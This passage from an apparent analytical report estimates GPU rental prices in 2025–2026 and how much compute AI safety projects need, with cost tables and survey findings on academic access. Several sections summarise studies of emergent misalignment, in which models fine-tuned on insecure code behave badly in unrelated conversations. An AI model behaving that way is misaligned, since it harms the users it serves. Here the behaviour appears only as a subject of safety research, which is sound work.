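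A comparison with October 2025 may also understate the loss, because rents were falling by about 15% a year before they rose. If they had kept falling at that rate for another six months, the one-year price in April 2026 would have been about $1.57 and the grant would have bought nearly 64,000 hours. The grant actually bought 35% fewer hours than that. Nobody can know whether the decline would have continued, though the industry expected it to.

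Another problem with the calculation is that the holder of a $100,000 grant could hardly have signed a one-year contract. Cloud companies usually rent H100s in servers of eight. Renting one server for a year came to about $119,000 at the October price and $165,000 at the March price, and SemiAnalysis' figures assume that the customer pays a quarter in advance. Small buyers mostly rent by the hour or the month. The grant would buy 38,500 GPU-hours at $2.60, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' on-demand range for October 2025, and 28,300 at $3.53, the median advertised rate a year later. That is a 26% loss, close to the loss at contract prices, although the two on-demand prices come from different samples.

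### Who rents from whom

SemiAnalysis divides the market into three parts. One is short-term rental, which covers on-demand and spot rentals and contracts under three months. Much of this capacity is left over from larger deals, although companies such as Runpod and Lambda specialize in short-term rental. Most researchers who rent for a single experiment use this part of the market.

Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years. The typical customers are AI startups and smaller labs, but large buyers also use these contracts when they can't get enough compute elsewhere, so SemiAnalysis considers the one-year price the most sensitive sign of scarcity. Long-term contracts run four or five years and are signed mainly by the big labs, which rent 50 megawatts or more at a time.

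Sellers have good reason to prefer long contracts, since one sale replaces dozens and a signed contract helps secure a loan. Customers who won't commit therefore have to pay more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly income that data-center companies earn per megawatt. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million. A three-year deal at IREN, another neocloud, brought in over $20 million, and five-year deals brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. At SemiAnalysis' ratio of about 480 GB300 chips per megawatt, customers paid roughly $9.50 per GPU-hour on the three-to-six-month contracts and $2.30 to $4.45 on the five-year deals.

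The chips and services in those deals differ, so flexibility doesn't explain the whole price gap. Even so, a researcher with a one-year grant is limited to the more expensive short-term deals, while a lab that can plan for 2031 can get lower long-term prices.

### Could a small buyer rent at all in spring 2026?

SemiAnalysis' table lists on-demand capacity as sold out from February through April. Because providers keep on-demand prices fixed, such a shortage doesn't show up in a price index. Some of the largest neoclouds stopped selling single nodes, which shut out anybody who wanted only eight GPUs. When SemiAnalysis looked for eight nodes, or 64 Hopper GPUs (H100s or H200s), half of the providers it asked were sold out, and most had no Hopper GPUs coming off contract.

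At $2.35 an hour per GPU, $100,000 rents 64 H100s for about four weeks. That is a large order for a university group, but a small team might want about that much for one ambitious training run. Waiting wouldn't have helped much, since customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

Spot rental, normally the cheap option, was also expensive. Customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, compared with SemiAnalysis' composite price of $3.68 for that chip in April.

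Contracts have also lengthened. CoreWeave's typical term went from about three years to four and then to five or six within two years, according to Rallies' *CoreWeave 2026 Compute Capacity Sold Out*. Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* reports that by the second quarter of 2026 the company had several customers for each GPU it switched on, and that in July it raised prices by about 25% across its range. In August it took out a loan backed by contracts that averaged only about three years, which is still longer than most research grants. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) says that the loan lets CoreWeave finance the shorter commitments that corporate customers prefer, and that such contracts can carry higher prices.

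This evidence that providers turn buyers away is more direct than a price index, but it comes largely from one firm that arranges rentals, sells data about them, and mostly helps AI labs find chips. SemiAnalysis didn't report on academics or nonprofits who had tried to rent. Still, if a broker with contacts across the industry struggled to find 64 GPUs, a graduate student would probably not have done better.

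### Has the shortage eased?

The market began to ease for large buyers in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" over the preceding weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic returned chips and that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Parekh also says that new limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could free up more capacity for American customers.

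*Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that brokers told The Information about AI startups with spare servers. Faisal writes that one of these startups earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, so it wasn't selling out of distress, and that multi-year rental prices were sliding. Subletting alone would be weak evidence of a glut, because SemiAnalysis had already heard of customers subletting their clusters at the height of the shortage, but subletting while multi-year prices fall is stronger evidence.

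Prices for smaller rentals had not clearly followed. In the week to November 28, EconoTimes' implied prices rose 2% for the H100, 5% for the B200 and 15% for the H200, and fell for the B300. All four are still below SpaceX's new price of about $11. *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* tracks hourly offers on Runpod, Vast.ai and other sites. On December 3, 24 of its 82 listings were at least 20% below their median for the previous 90 days.

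Small orders, at least, were possible again, though outside the big neoclouds they may never have stopped being possible. The October sample of advertised H100 rates covered 34 providers. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* lists chips up to the B300 with no contract and a one-hour minimum, but an advertised machine may not be free when someone asks for it. From the record, I think a buyer could rent a single GPU for a day throughout the autumn, at a higher price, but it remained doubtful that one could rent 64 linked H100s for a month. Repeating SemiAnalysis' search from the spring could settle whether the larger order was possible.

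### Where compute stayed cheap

Older and less popular chips rent for far less than the headline prices. On November 14, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which follows two marketplaces, listed the cheapest A100 at $0.53 an hour. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* showed A100s from $0.13 in September and even an H100 at $0.16. Offers that low are probably errors, or single machines that the owner can take back at any moment, so few people can rent at those prices.

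The lowest listed price also changes quickly. The $0.53 A100 had cost half as much a week earlier, while the price of the cheapest A10, a smaller card, fell by 71% over the same week. Short jobs on a single GPU can take advantage of these swings, but a project that needs the same eight GPUs for months can't budget around them.

Older chips rent for less partly because they are slower. Training Pythia-1B, for example, takes about 1,730 hours on A100s but only 770 on H100s. The job would cost about $920 on A100s at $0.53 an hour, and about $1,060 on H100s at July's lowest price of $1.38. The A100s' hourly price is 62% lower, but using them would save only 13%.

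AMD's chips may be a better bargain. The December tracker's cheapest offer per gigabyte of memory was an AMD MI300X with 192 gigabytes, at $0.50 an hour. That is more than twice the memory of an H100 for a fraction of the rent, which matters to interpretability researchers who need to fit a large open-weight model in memory. But much research code relies on Nvidia's software, so somebody has to adapt it.

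A dollar buys more research compute in 2026 than it did in 2023, though usually less than in 2025 because of the recent price rise. The H100 composite price fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, which would have cut the cost of the Pythia-1B run from about $5,100 to $2,200 even on the same chip. SemiAnalysis expects improving technology to keep lowering the cost of compute.

### Buying a machine instead

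Universities that have to replace their own machines face a separate rise in memory prices. According to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for DDR5, the main memory in most new servers, were heading for about five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026, and prices for LPDDR5, a low-power type, were heading for about four times.

SemiAnalysis does not say how much the price of finished servers rose. For illustration, if memory made up 10% of a server's price and became five times as expensive, the server would cost 40% more, before the extra margin that server makers added. A department with a fixed equipment budget could then buy only five servers instead of the seven it had planned.

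Higher rents make an owned machine pay for itself sooner, unless server prices rise by a similar proportion. The one-year H100 rent rose 41% from October 2025 to April 2026. If server prices rose by about as much, a university would still have to run a machine for about as many hours as before to make buying cheaper than renting, and it would need about 40% more money upfront.

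## How much compute does safety research need?

How much a price rise hurts a project depends on how many GPU-hours it uses. Safety papers from 2025 and 2026 report anything from a few minutes on one workstation card to a $476,000 contract for time on 128 H100s. Many projects use between 100 and 5,000 GPU-hours.

The size of the model determines the minimum memory a researcher needs. Each parameter usually takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good desktop graphics card. A model with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes, which is more than one H100 can hold. Researchers can store each parameter in four bits instead, which cuts the memory needed to a quarter but makes the model slightly less accurate. Training a model takes more memory than running it.

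### Reading and steering activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. To probe a model, a researcher trains a small classifier on the activations to test whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a request is harmful. To steer a model, a researcher adds chosen numbers to the activations and looks at how the answers change. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so both often need little more compute than running the model.

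The steering analysis in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) took under two minutes per layer on an A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory, so a 32-layer model would take about an hour. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covered six models, each of which took 15 to 24 hours on an H100. The whole project used about 200 H100-hours and 50 H200-hours, including preliminary experiments.

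Steering takes a lot of compute when researchers search for the best way to do it. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports a total of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Generating the 100 answers for a single test took about four minutes with a 27-billion-parameter model on one H100, or five minutes with a 70-billion-parameter model on two. Another model then graded the answers in about 30 seconds. The total was large because the researchers repeated this test across many layers, steering strengths and random seeds.

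Some projects need only a few chips but need them for a long time. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers searched a million documents for text that activates particular features inside the models. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, this took about eight days on a shared cluster. If it ran on one A100, that is only about 190 GPU-hours, but on a spot machine an interruption could lose days of work unless the program saved its progress.

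### Training sparse autoencoders

A single activation usually mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to split the mixture into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. It approximates the activations *a* as

*a* ≈ *b* + *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + … + *fₘdₘ*

where each *d* is a fixed direction for one feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active on the current text, and *b* is a constant. The number of features *m* is much larger than the number of activations, but only a few features should be active at once.

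University groups can train many small SAEs with little compute. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 90, each on about 500 million tokens (units of text, usually a short word or part of one). Training took about 230 GPU-hours (114 hours on two A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, used a single workstation with four Quadro RTX 6000s, which Nvidia launched in 2018. They trained 162 configurations, at 30 minutes to two hours each, and spent another 150–200 GPU-hours on evaluation. If each configuration ran on one card, the four cards could have done everything in less than a week. A group that already owns such a workstation can do this work even if GPU rents rise.

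Testing SAEs can take far more compute than training them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used about 84 H100-hours to train 16 SAEs on a language model, then another 500–650 to run six tests on 244 snapshots saved during training. The researchers estimate that the whole project used two to three times the hours they itemized, or roughly 1,400 to 2,600.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports using 500 A100-hours, plus another 100 for preliminary work. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used more compute, 1,000–1,200 H200-hours, not counting exploratory runs. Transcoders are related to SAEs and imitate how a part of the model transforms its input.

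Researchers also have to work out what each feature means, usually by using another language model. According to Zhang and Wang, older methods that relied on closed models would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, cut this to about $1,300 by using an open-weight model and a simpler test. In the new test, the model judges only whether a passage contains the feature, rather than predicting the feature's activity on every token.

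The labs have trained far larger SAEs than the ones Zhang and Wang evaluated, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features. They cite one from Anthropic with 34 million features, of which only about 12 million were ever active, and one with 16 million that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. An SAE normally computes a value for every feature on every token, so one with 34 million features needs over 250 times as much computation per token as one with 128,000, even if the underlying models are the same size.

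### Fine-tuning models to study misbehavior

Fine-tuning needn't cost much either. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) studies preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. It measures the margin, log(*P*(better)/*P*(worse)), where *P* is the probability that the model gives an answer. The paper's theory implies that the margin keeps growing under one common method, DPO, but settles at a fixed value under another, IPO. In seven models from five families, the margin reached 204 to 1,540 under DPO and stayed below 8 under IPO.

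Some questions about alignment don't take much compute. The project took 153 GPU-hours on A100s, spread over about 214 runs of 20 to 90 minutes. Each run needed only one GPU because the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. All three authors work at Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips, so a chip shortage probably wasn't why the project was small.

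*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that training took about 120 GPU-hours on a single workstation card. A 14-billion-parameter model took about 15 hours per run, and repeats add to the total. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared five training methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. Those 45 combinations used 450–600 GPU-hours, and exploratory runs brought the project total to 800–1,000.

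Testing more models also increases the compute a project needs. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report on their own activations. A single fine-tuning run took one to four hours on an A40 or L40S, both cheaper data-center cards, but the main experiments used about 1,640 GPU-hours. Repeating part of the work on other models took another 100 to 1,000 GPU-hours.

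These projects are cheap partly because they use small models, which don't always show the behavior that worries researchers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and the effect was concentrated among models with more than 200 billion parameters. A model that size takes at least 400 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher would normally rent a server with eight H100s just to run it. At October prices of about $2.73 per chip per hour, the server costs about $520 a day.

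Smaller models can still be useful for this question. Earlier researchers had found strong emergent misalignment in a model with 32 billion parameters, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment* used models with 7 to 27 billion. But someone who tests only a few small models and finds nothing can't conclude that a large one is safe.

### Training models from scratch

Researchers studying how the original training data shape a model's behavior may have to train a new model for each version of the data. Each training run takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

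*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which tests whether alignment can begin during pre-training, shows how quickly compute needs grow with model size and training data. Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens took 790 GPU-hours on GH200s, which combine an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens took 6,300 GPU-hours. The formula gives about 8.8 times as many operations for the larger model, but the chips ran slightly more efficiently, so GPU-hours grew about eightfold. The larger run finished in 40 hours because it used 160 GPUs at once, but it would have taken over a month on eight.

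Image models can be smaller, but researchers still need many of them. *No Safe Dose* (2026) used 21 pre-training runs to study how unsafe training images affect what a model generates. Including labeling and testing, the first set of experiments took about 3,400 H100-hours, and follow-up work took about 2,900 hours on newer GB200s.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is among the largest projects outside the frontier labs. The researchers filtered the pre-training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models to make them safer and harder to tamper with. All the pre-training ran on 128 H100s under the $476,000 contract. By the same formula, and at the efficiency of the 3-billion-parameter model above, one run on 500 billion tokens would take about 14,000 GPU-hours, or less than five days on that cluster. Much of the expense of such a project therefore comes from training several models to compare.

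At the one-year price of $1.95 an hour in mid-2025, $476,000 would buy about 244,000 H100-hours. Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, which could supply that much compute in about 15 minutes.

### Which projects would a doubled price stop?

*Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists Massed Compute's prices for October 8, 2026. An A100 cost $1.35 to $1.38 an hour, an H100 $2.73 and an H200 $3.62. The table applies those rates to several of the projects. It uses the H100 rate for GH200s and for the steering project, which ran on a mixture of chips, so those two costs are rougher.

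| Project | Compute | Cost, October 2026 | At twice the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, preference training | 153 A100-hours | $210 | $420 |
| *Steerable but Not Decodable* | 200 H100-hours, 50 H200-hours | $730 | $1,450 |
| *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* | 600 A100-hours | $830 | $1,660 |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | 1,000–1,200 H200-hours | $3,600–4,300 | $7,200–8,700 |
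| *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* | 4,000 GPU-hours | $10,900 | $21,800 |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, one 3-billion-parameter run | 6,300 GH200-hours | $17,200 | $34,400 |
| 64 H100s for 30 days | 46,080 H100-hours | $126,000 | $252,000 |

The 153-hour project costs about $210. Even at three times the reported hours and twice the price, it would cost under $1,300, which would stop hardly any funded project.

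Renting 64 H100s for a month costs $126,000 at Massed Compute's rate and $163,000 at the median advertised rate EconoTimes gave for mid-October. Foresight Institute's grants are typically no more than $100,000, so one would not have covered the rental even before the price doubled. A team with $200,000 could afford it at October prices but not at twice those prices.

If compute prices double, a team can no longer afford projects that used to cost between half of its compute budget and all of it. Suppose a team sets aside $10,000 of a grant for compute. In October that bought about 3,700 H100-hours, and at twice the price it would buy about 1,800. The team could still afford most of the projects described above. The SAE benchmark study, at 1,400 to 2,600 hours, might not fit the budget, and the 4,000-hour steering study was already slightly too expensive in October.

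Researchers who need newer chips can already face a doubling in price. The transcoder project would cost $3,600–4,300 at Massed Compute's October price for the H200, but $6,900–8,300 at the $6.88 an hour that EconoTimes reported in late November. Part of the difference comes from comparing two price sources, but a researcher who can't get the cheaper offer still has to pay the higher price.

Many teams would shrink a project before canceling it. Of the 21 pre-training runs in *No Safe Dose*, eight repeated two of the conditions with different random seeds. Dropping those eight would cut the number of runs by over a third and still leave a publishable paper, but the researchers would have less evidence about whether their result was due to chance.

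Better methods can also make up for higher prices. Lee, Park and colleagues (*THINKSAFE*, 2026) restored safe behavior in reasoning models with examples the models generated themselves. On the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, this took about one-seventh as long as a reinforcement learning method and gave safer answers. Saving that much compute time more than offsets a doubled price, though researchers can't count on finding such a method for every problem.

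### What evaluators pay for

Evaluators of closed models mostly buy tokens from the labs, so they benefited when model prices fell during 2026. Evaluators who run open-weight models on rented chips still pay the higher rental prices.

The bill for an evaluation is

cost = tasks × repeats × tokens per run × price per token

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports one of the larger public evaluations of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total and averaged about $1.84 and 115,000 tokens each.

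The cost of running an agent can grow faster than the length of its task, because the agent usually sends the model the entire record of its work at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, the model reads *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. At 1,000 tokens per step, the model reads 210,000 tokens in a 20-step task and about 20 million in a 200-step task, which is almost a hundred times as many for a task ten times as long. Bills grow more slowly than this, since labs charge less for text that the model has recently processed and some agents shorten their records. But if the average run in Narayanan's exercise had cost 50 times as much, the total would have been $2 million. Falling token prices don't help evaluators much if the tasks they need to test are getting longer.

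Repeated runs add to the cost because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. If Narayanan's runs were spread evenly, each pairing of a model and a benchmark got about 270 runs for about $500. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate would be about 3 percentage points. Halving that error would take four times as many runs and raise the total cost to $160,000.

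Safety evaluators often look for rare behavior, which takes even more runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a thousand runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs. At $1.84 each, that costs about $5,500 for one model in one scenario. Evaluators may also have to pay for several settings, because the most expensive one may not show what a model can do. Narayanan found that making models reason for longer lowered accuracy in most runs.

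Rate limits can also slow evaluators down. Narayanan's system cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours by running hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, which helps only if the lab accepts that many requests. At a limit of, say, 100,000 tokens a minute, processing the 2.5 billion tokens in Narayanan's logs would take about 17 days. A lab that is short of chips can tighten these limits without changing its prices, much as cloud companies sell out of GPUs at a fixed rate. And if a lab releases a model only to selected customers, other evaluators can't buy access at any price.

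### Is compute a large cost beside salaries?

People who support safety research disagree about how much compute to fund. Some worry that a single experiment can cost $10,000 to $50,000 that could have gone to charities that save lives, and that funders scrutinize new hires more carefully than experiments. They have heard of compute budgets that would spend the equivalent of a good annual salary within a month, or even within days. Others reply that $10,000 rarely decides whether a project is worth doing, because the researchers' time costs far more. Some oppose funding more experiments because AI companies already run plenty and because they think experiments can't solve the hardest parts of alignment.

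The first two camps may have different projects in mind. Suppose a researcher costs $150,000 a year, including overheads, and spends three months on a project, so that their time costs $37,500. Compute would then be less than 1% of the total cost for a project like the one by Xu and colleagues, 23% for the 4,000-hour steering study and 77% for a project that uses 64 H100s for a month. Doubling the price of compute would therefore raise the total cost by less than 1% for the first project, 23% for the second and 77% for the third.

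On the same assumption, $150,000 rents about six H100s around the clock for a year. An organization therefore spends more on compute than on staff only if each researcher keeps more than six H100s running all year. For B200s, at the late-November price of $9.52 an hour, the threshold is fewer than two. Most of the projects above use far less than that. Projects that train models from scratch can easily exceed it, and the $476,000 contract for *Deep Ignorance* would have paid about three researchers for a year.

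Compute can be hard to afford even when it is a small share of a project's budget. A grant may cover a salary and little else, and a student whose stipend comes from the university may have no money for compute. That student might not be able to pay $4,000 for a transcoder study, even though the student's time costs much more.

### Closed models' internals

Many interpretability experiments are impossible on the labs' best models, however much compute an outside researcher can afford, because the labs don't release the parameters. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) shows what such a researcher can do with an open-weight model. Working alone at Princeton, Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter model: the original, one trained to follow instructions safely, and one trained further on insecure code.

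Giordani used two sets of training examples with identical insecure code as the answers. Only in one set did the user explain that the code was for legitimate teaching or research. Giordani then computed each example's gradient, the direction in which training would move the model's parameters. Gradients within a set tended to be similar, while gradients from different sets were often unrelated or opposed. The same code pushed the parameters in different directions depending on the request, so the model was not just learning to copy the code. Giordani concluded that the training had eroded the model's earlier safety training.

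Emergent misalignment also appears in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only OpenAI's researchers can repeat this experiment on it. Shared services that let outsiders inspect large models still work only when the service's operator has access to the model's parameters.

Lack of access also limits which remedies outsiders can test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that open-weight models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Choosing when to stop requires examining copies of the model saved during training. For closed models whose fine-tuning services don't provide those copies, the researchers used a lower learning rate, which makes smaller changes at each step, and this removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

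## How much compute do university researchers have, and does the shortage change their work?

Before GPU rental prices rose, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs for a few days at a time. Khandelwal and colleagues found this in April 2024 by surveying 50 researchers at 35 institutions, about 60% of them PhD students. Better-equipped researchers could use four GPUs for weeks or 8 to 16 for days, but only 10% of respondents had access to H100s.

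Four GPUs running for five days supply 480 GPU-hours, which is plenty for a small safety project such as the study of preference training that used 153 GPU-hours. A project needing 1,640 GPU-hours would take 17 days on the same four GPUs. The 3-billion-parameter pre-training run that used 6,300 GPU-hours would take over nine weeks on four similar chips.

Some clusters also limit the size of a single job. In the April 2024 survey, 41% of respondents said their cluster could not run one job across several servers, so they could not run a model too big for one server, however long they waited. Resources varied widely between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s.

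Similarly, Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few teams used far more. In their survey of first authors, the figures were steady from year to year, and one to four GPUs was always the most common range. SemiAnalysis' composite H100 price fell by about 40% between late 2023 and late 2024, but cheaper rental apparently didn't lead researchers to use many more chips. If most of them weren't renting, a price rise should have little immediate effect either.

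In the language-processing papers that Chen and colleagues collected, the median speed of the reported hardware rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, a nearly 14-fold increase. Most of the increase came from newer chips and from machines with three to eight GPUs. University compute was therefore growing before 2026, so a squeeze might slow that growth rather than reverse it.

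### Owning a machine postpones the higher price

A university that owns its GPUs pays for electricity, repairs and staff, none of which depends directly on the rental price of those chips. Higher prices affect it when it replaces or adds machines.

Suppose a university keeps GPUs for five years and replaces a fifth of them each year. If servers cost 40% more for one year and the budget stays fixed, the university buys 29% fewer GPUs that year, but its total stock ends up about 6% smaller than it would have been. A researcher who rents GPUs on a fixed budget loses 29% of their compute as soon as rents rise by 40%. The university would lose that much only if server prices stayed that high for five years.

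Many universities don't replace machines so evenly. One that bought a whole cluster at once isn't affected by higher prices until the cluster wears out, and then it faces the full increase. Setonix, a national supercomputer, is in that position. An inquiry heard that the government faces a "critical decision" about it, according to Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced* (2026).

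It is not clear how many academics are protected from rental prices by owning hardware. The finding that 85% had no cloud budget suggests that nearly all of them are. But *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a mid-2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States, 82% of academics used machines on their own premises but only 46% used nothing else. Both results can be true, because academics without a cloud budget can still use a cloud if a company donates credits or a collaborator pays. These academics don't face market prices directly, but they depend on a donor or collaborator who does.

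*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a more recent survey in Britain, which the government commissioned from the consultancy Technopolis. Almost half of the users, across industry and academia, ran their work on local or private clusters. National facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use, although Technopolis warned that its way of recruiting respondents probably overrepresented users of those facilities. The survey gives no earlier figures for comparison, so we can't tell whether academics were moving away from rented chips.

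### Some universities bought more GPUs in 2026

Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, announced in March 2026 that it was more than doubling its cluster. That same month, SemiAnalysis found it nearly impossible to rent an H100 for any length of time. The cluster now has 1,144 GPUs, including 424 H200s and 384 H100s. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) reports that the university may spend about $25 million on another cluster of roughly that size, which all its researchers could use.

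If those numbers hold, each GPU would cost about $22,000. At Massed Compute's October price, the same money would rent one H100 for eleven months. Harvard would also have to pay for power, space and engineers, but a busy machine that lasts several years should still be much cheaper than renting. The Kempner decided several years ago to buy instead of rent, so the 2026 prices didn't cause that choice, though they have made it look better.

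Few universities could copy it, because the institute began with a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. According to a 2024 Yale report, $150 million of that was set aside for computing over 15 years, including engineers' salaries.

Even with that money, the Kempner normally limits each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several people may share, to 96. On 16 GPUs, the 6,300-GPU-hour training run would take about 16 days. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, told The Harvard Crimson that demand for GPUs around the university was "essentially infinite". He hopes a larger cluster will let researchers use many GPUs for months on one project, which academics have mostly been unable to do. If researchers at one of the best-equipped universities want far more GPUs than they can get, academics would probably be short of them at any price they are likely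 to see. Complaints of scarcity elsewhere therefore aren't good evidence about rents.

Research spending at other universities has grown unevenly. Allen and Taufer report figures for 57 US computing departments. In the latest year of a 2025 survey, spending at the 90th percentile rose 60%, from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. These figures cover all research spending, including salaries, and end before the 2026 price rise. Still, a department can absorb a 41% rise in the price of an H100 contract if its income grows by 60%, but not if its income is flat.

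In a survey commissioned by the storage company Wasabi, 46% of the 241 education respondents intended to raise their AI spending, according to Campus Technology's *AI Budgets in Education Show No Sign of Decline* (2026). The survey did not separate GPUs for research from other AI spending.

### Has anybody lost a project?

No published survey appears to compare academics' access to GPUs before and after the price rise. When Allen and Taufer wrote about access to computing in November 2026, they still relied on the April 2024 survey for the number of GPUs a researcher can use, and they called for new surveys and interviews. None of the few reports covering 2026 links a lost project to GPU rental prices.

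The clearest case of a smaller project comes from India. According to AI Productivity, Pravallika Sree Rayanoothala, a plant pathologist at Centurion University of Technology and Management, told the journal Nature that her team had cut the number of crops in a disease-forecasting system it was building and now splits its data into smaller pieces. The cause was the price of memory chips, which rose by 55 to 60% in contracts for the first quarter of 2026 as manufacturers turned more of their output over to AI. AI demand therefore reduced this team's research by raising the price of equipment, and the team would have had the same problem if GPU rents had stayed flat.

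Australian academics are having trouble getting access to shared machines. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that AI research at universities is adding to demand for already overstretched supercomputers, and that academics are turning to private facilities that may not suit their work. This extra demand comes from academics, so queues could have grown even if AI labs had bought no more chips. But academics who move from public to private machines may start to pay close to the market price, which would expose more of them to future price increases.

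Compute is not the most common bottleneck in safety work either. In Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development*, 15% of practitioners named compute and resources as their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment, behind human feedback (30%), evaluation (24%) and gaps in theory (22%). Prolific sells access to people who give such feedback, so it has an interest in human feedback ranking first. A practitioner at a company with its own GPUs may also answer quite differently from a PhD student, and the 15% who chose compute could be the ones whose projects need the most of it.

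This evidence is thin and doesn't prove that the shortage has had no effect. A student who gives up on an experiment because the GPUs cost too much usually leaves no record of it.

### How to find out

University clusters already collect some of the missing data. The scheduler, the program that decides which job runs next, records how many GPUs each user requested, how long the job waited and how long it ran. Universities could compare their logs from autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. Longer waits alone wouldn't prove much, because existing users may want more computing time. Stronger evidence would be many new accounts belonging to people who used to rent GPUs, and universities could ask new users whether they did.

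A better test would compare universities whose clusters were due for replacement at different times. Suppose two universities each bought a cluster with a five-year life, one in 2021 and the other in 2024. Only the first had to replace its machines at 2026 prices, which neither university could have foreseen when it bought its cluster. If the first ended up with a smaller cluster than it had planned, or put off the purchase, while the second carried on as before, the difference would be a fair estimate of the effect of higher equipment prices. A study would need many such pairs, since any one university may have had other reasons to cut back.

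Measuring the effect of compute rental prices would require surveying researchers who rent. In a survey of 50 people, 85% of whom have no cloud budget, only seven or eight could report a change in what their money buys. A survey with the same mix would need almost 700 respondents to include 100 academics with a cloud budget. It should ask for their GPU-hours in a named month of 2025 and again in 2026, and which experiments they dropped and why. Satisfaction scores wouldn't be enough, because academics were already dissatisfied when rental prices were falling.

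### What researchers say holds them back

The 2022 survey by Gelles and colleagues is the largest direct survey of AI researchers about their constraints, with 410 complete responses, two thirds of them from academia. Respondents gave compute a smaller role than most discussions do. 90% rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half said they would spend the extra money first on people, and about a fifth on compute.

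In a survey by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, respondents at universities and companies gave similar answers. Academics spent less money on compute for their most demanding project but reported about as many GPU-hours. They were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about the next decade. Most academics did not cite compute as a major reason to leave for a job in industry.

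But 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they lacked compute. Rejecting a project outright for that reason was rarer, and 43% had never done so. Heavy users of compute worried more about future access and were more likely to put compute first in their budgets, so the average answer is a poor guide to a group that trains models from scratch.

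The survey is also out of date. Its respondents answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Hao and colleagues, papers on large general-purpose models made up 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 and 35% in 2024. Some researchers who needed few GPUs in 2022 have probably since moved to work that needs more.

### Do papers with more GPUs get more citations?

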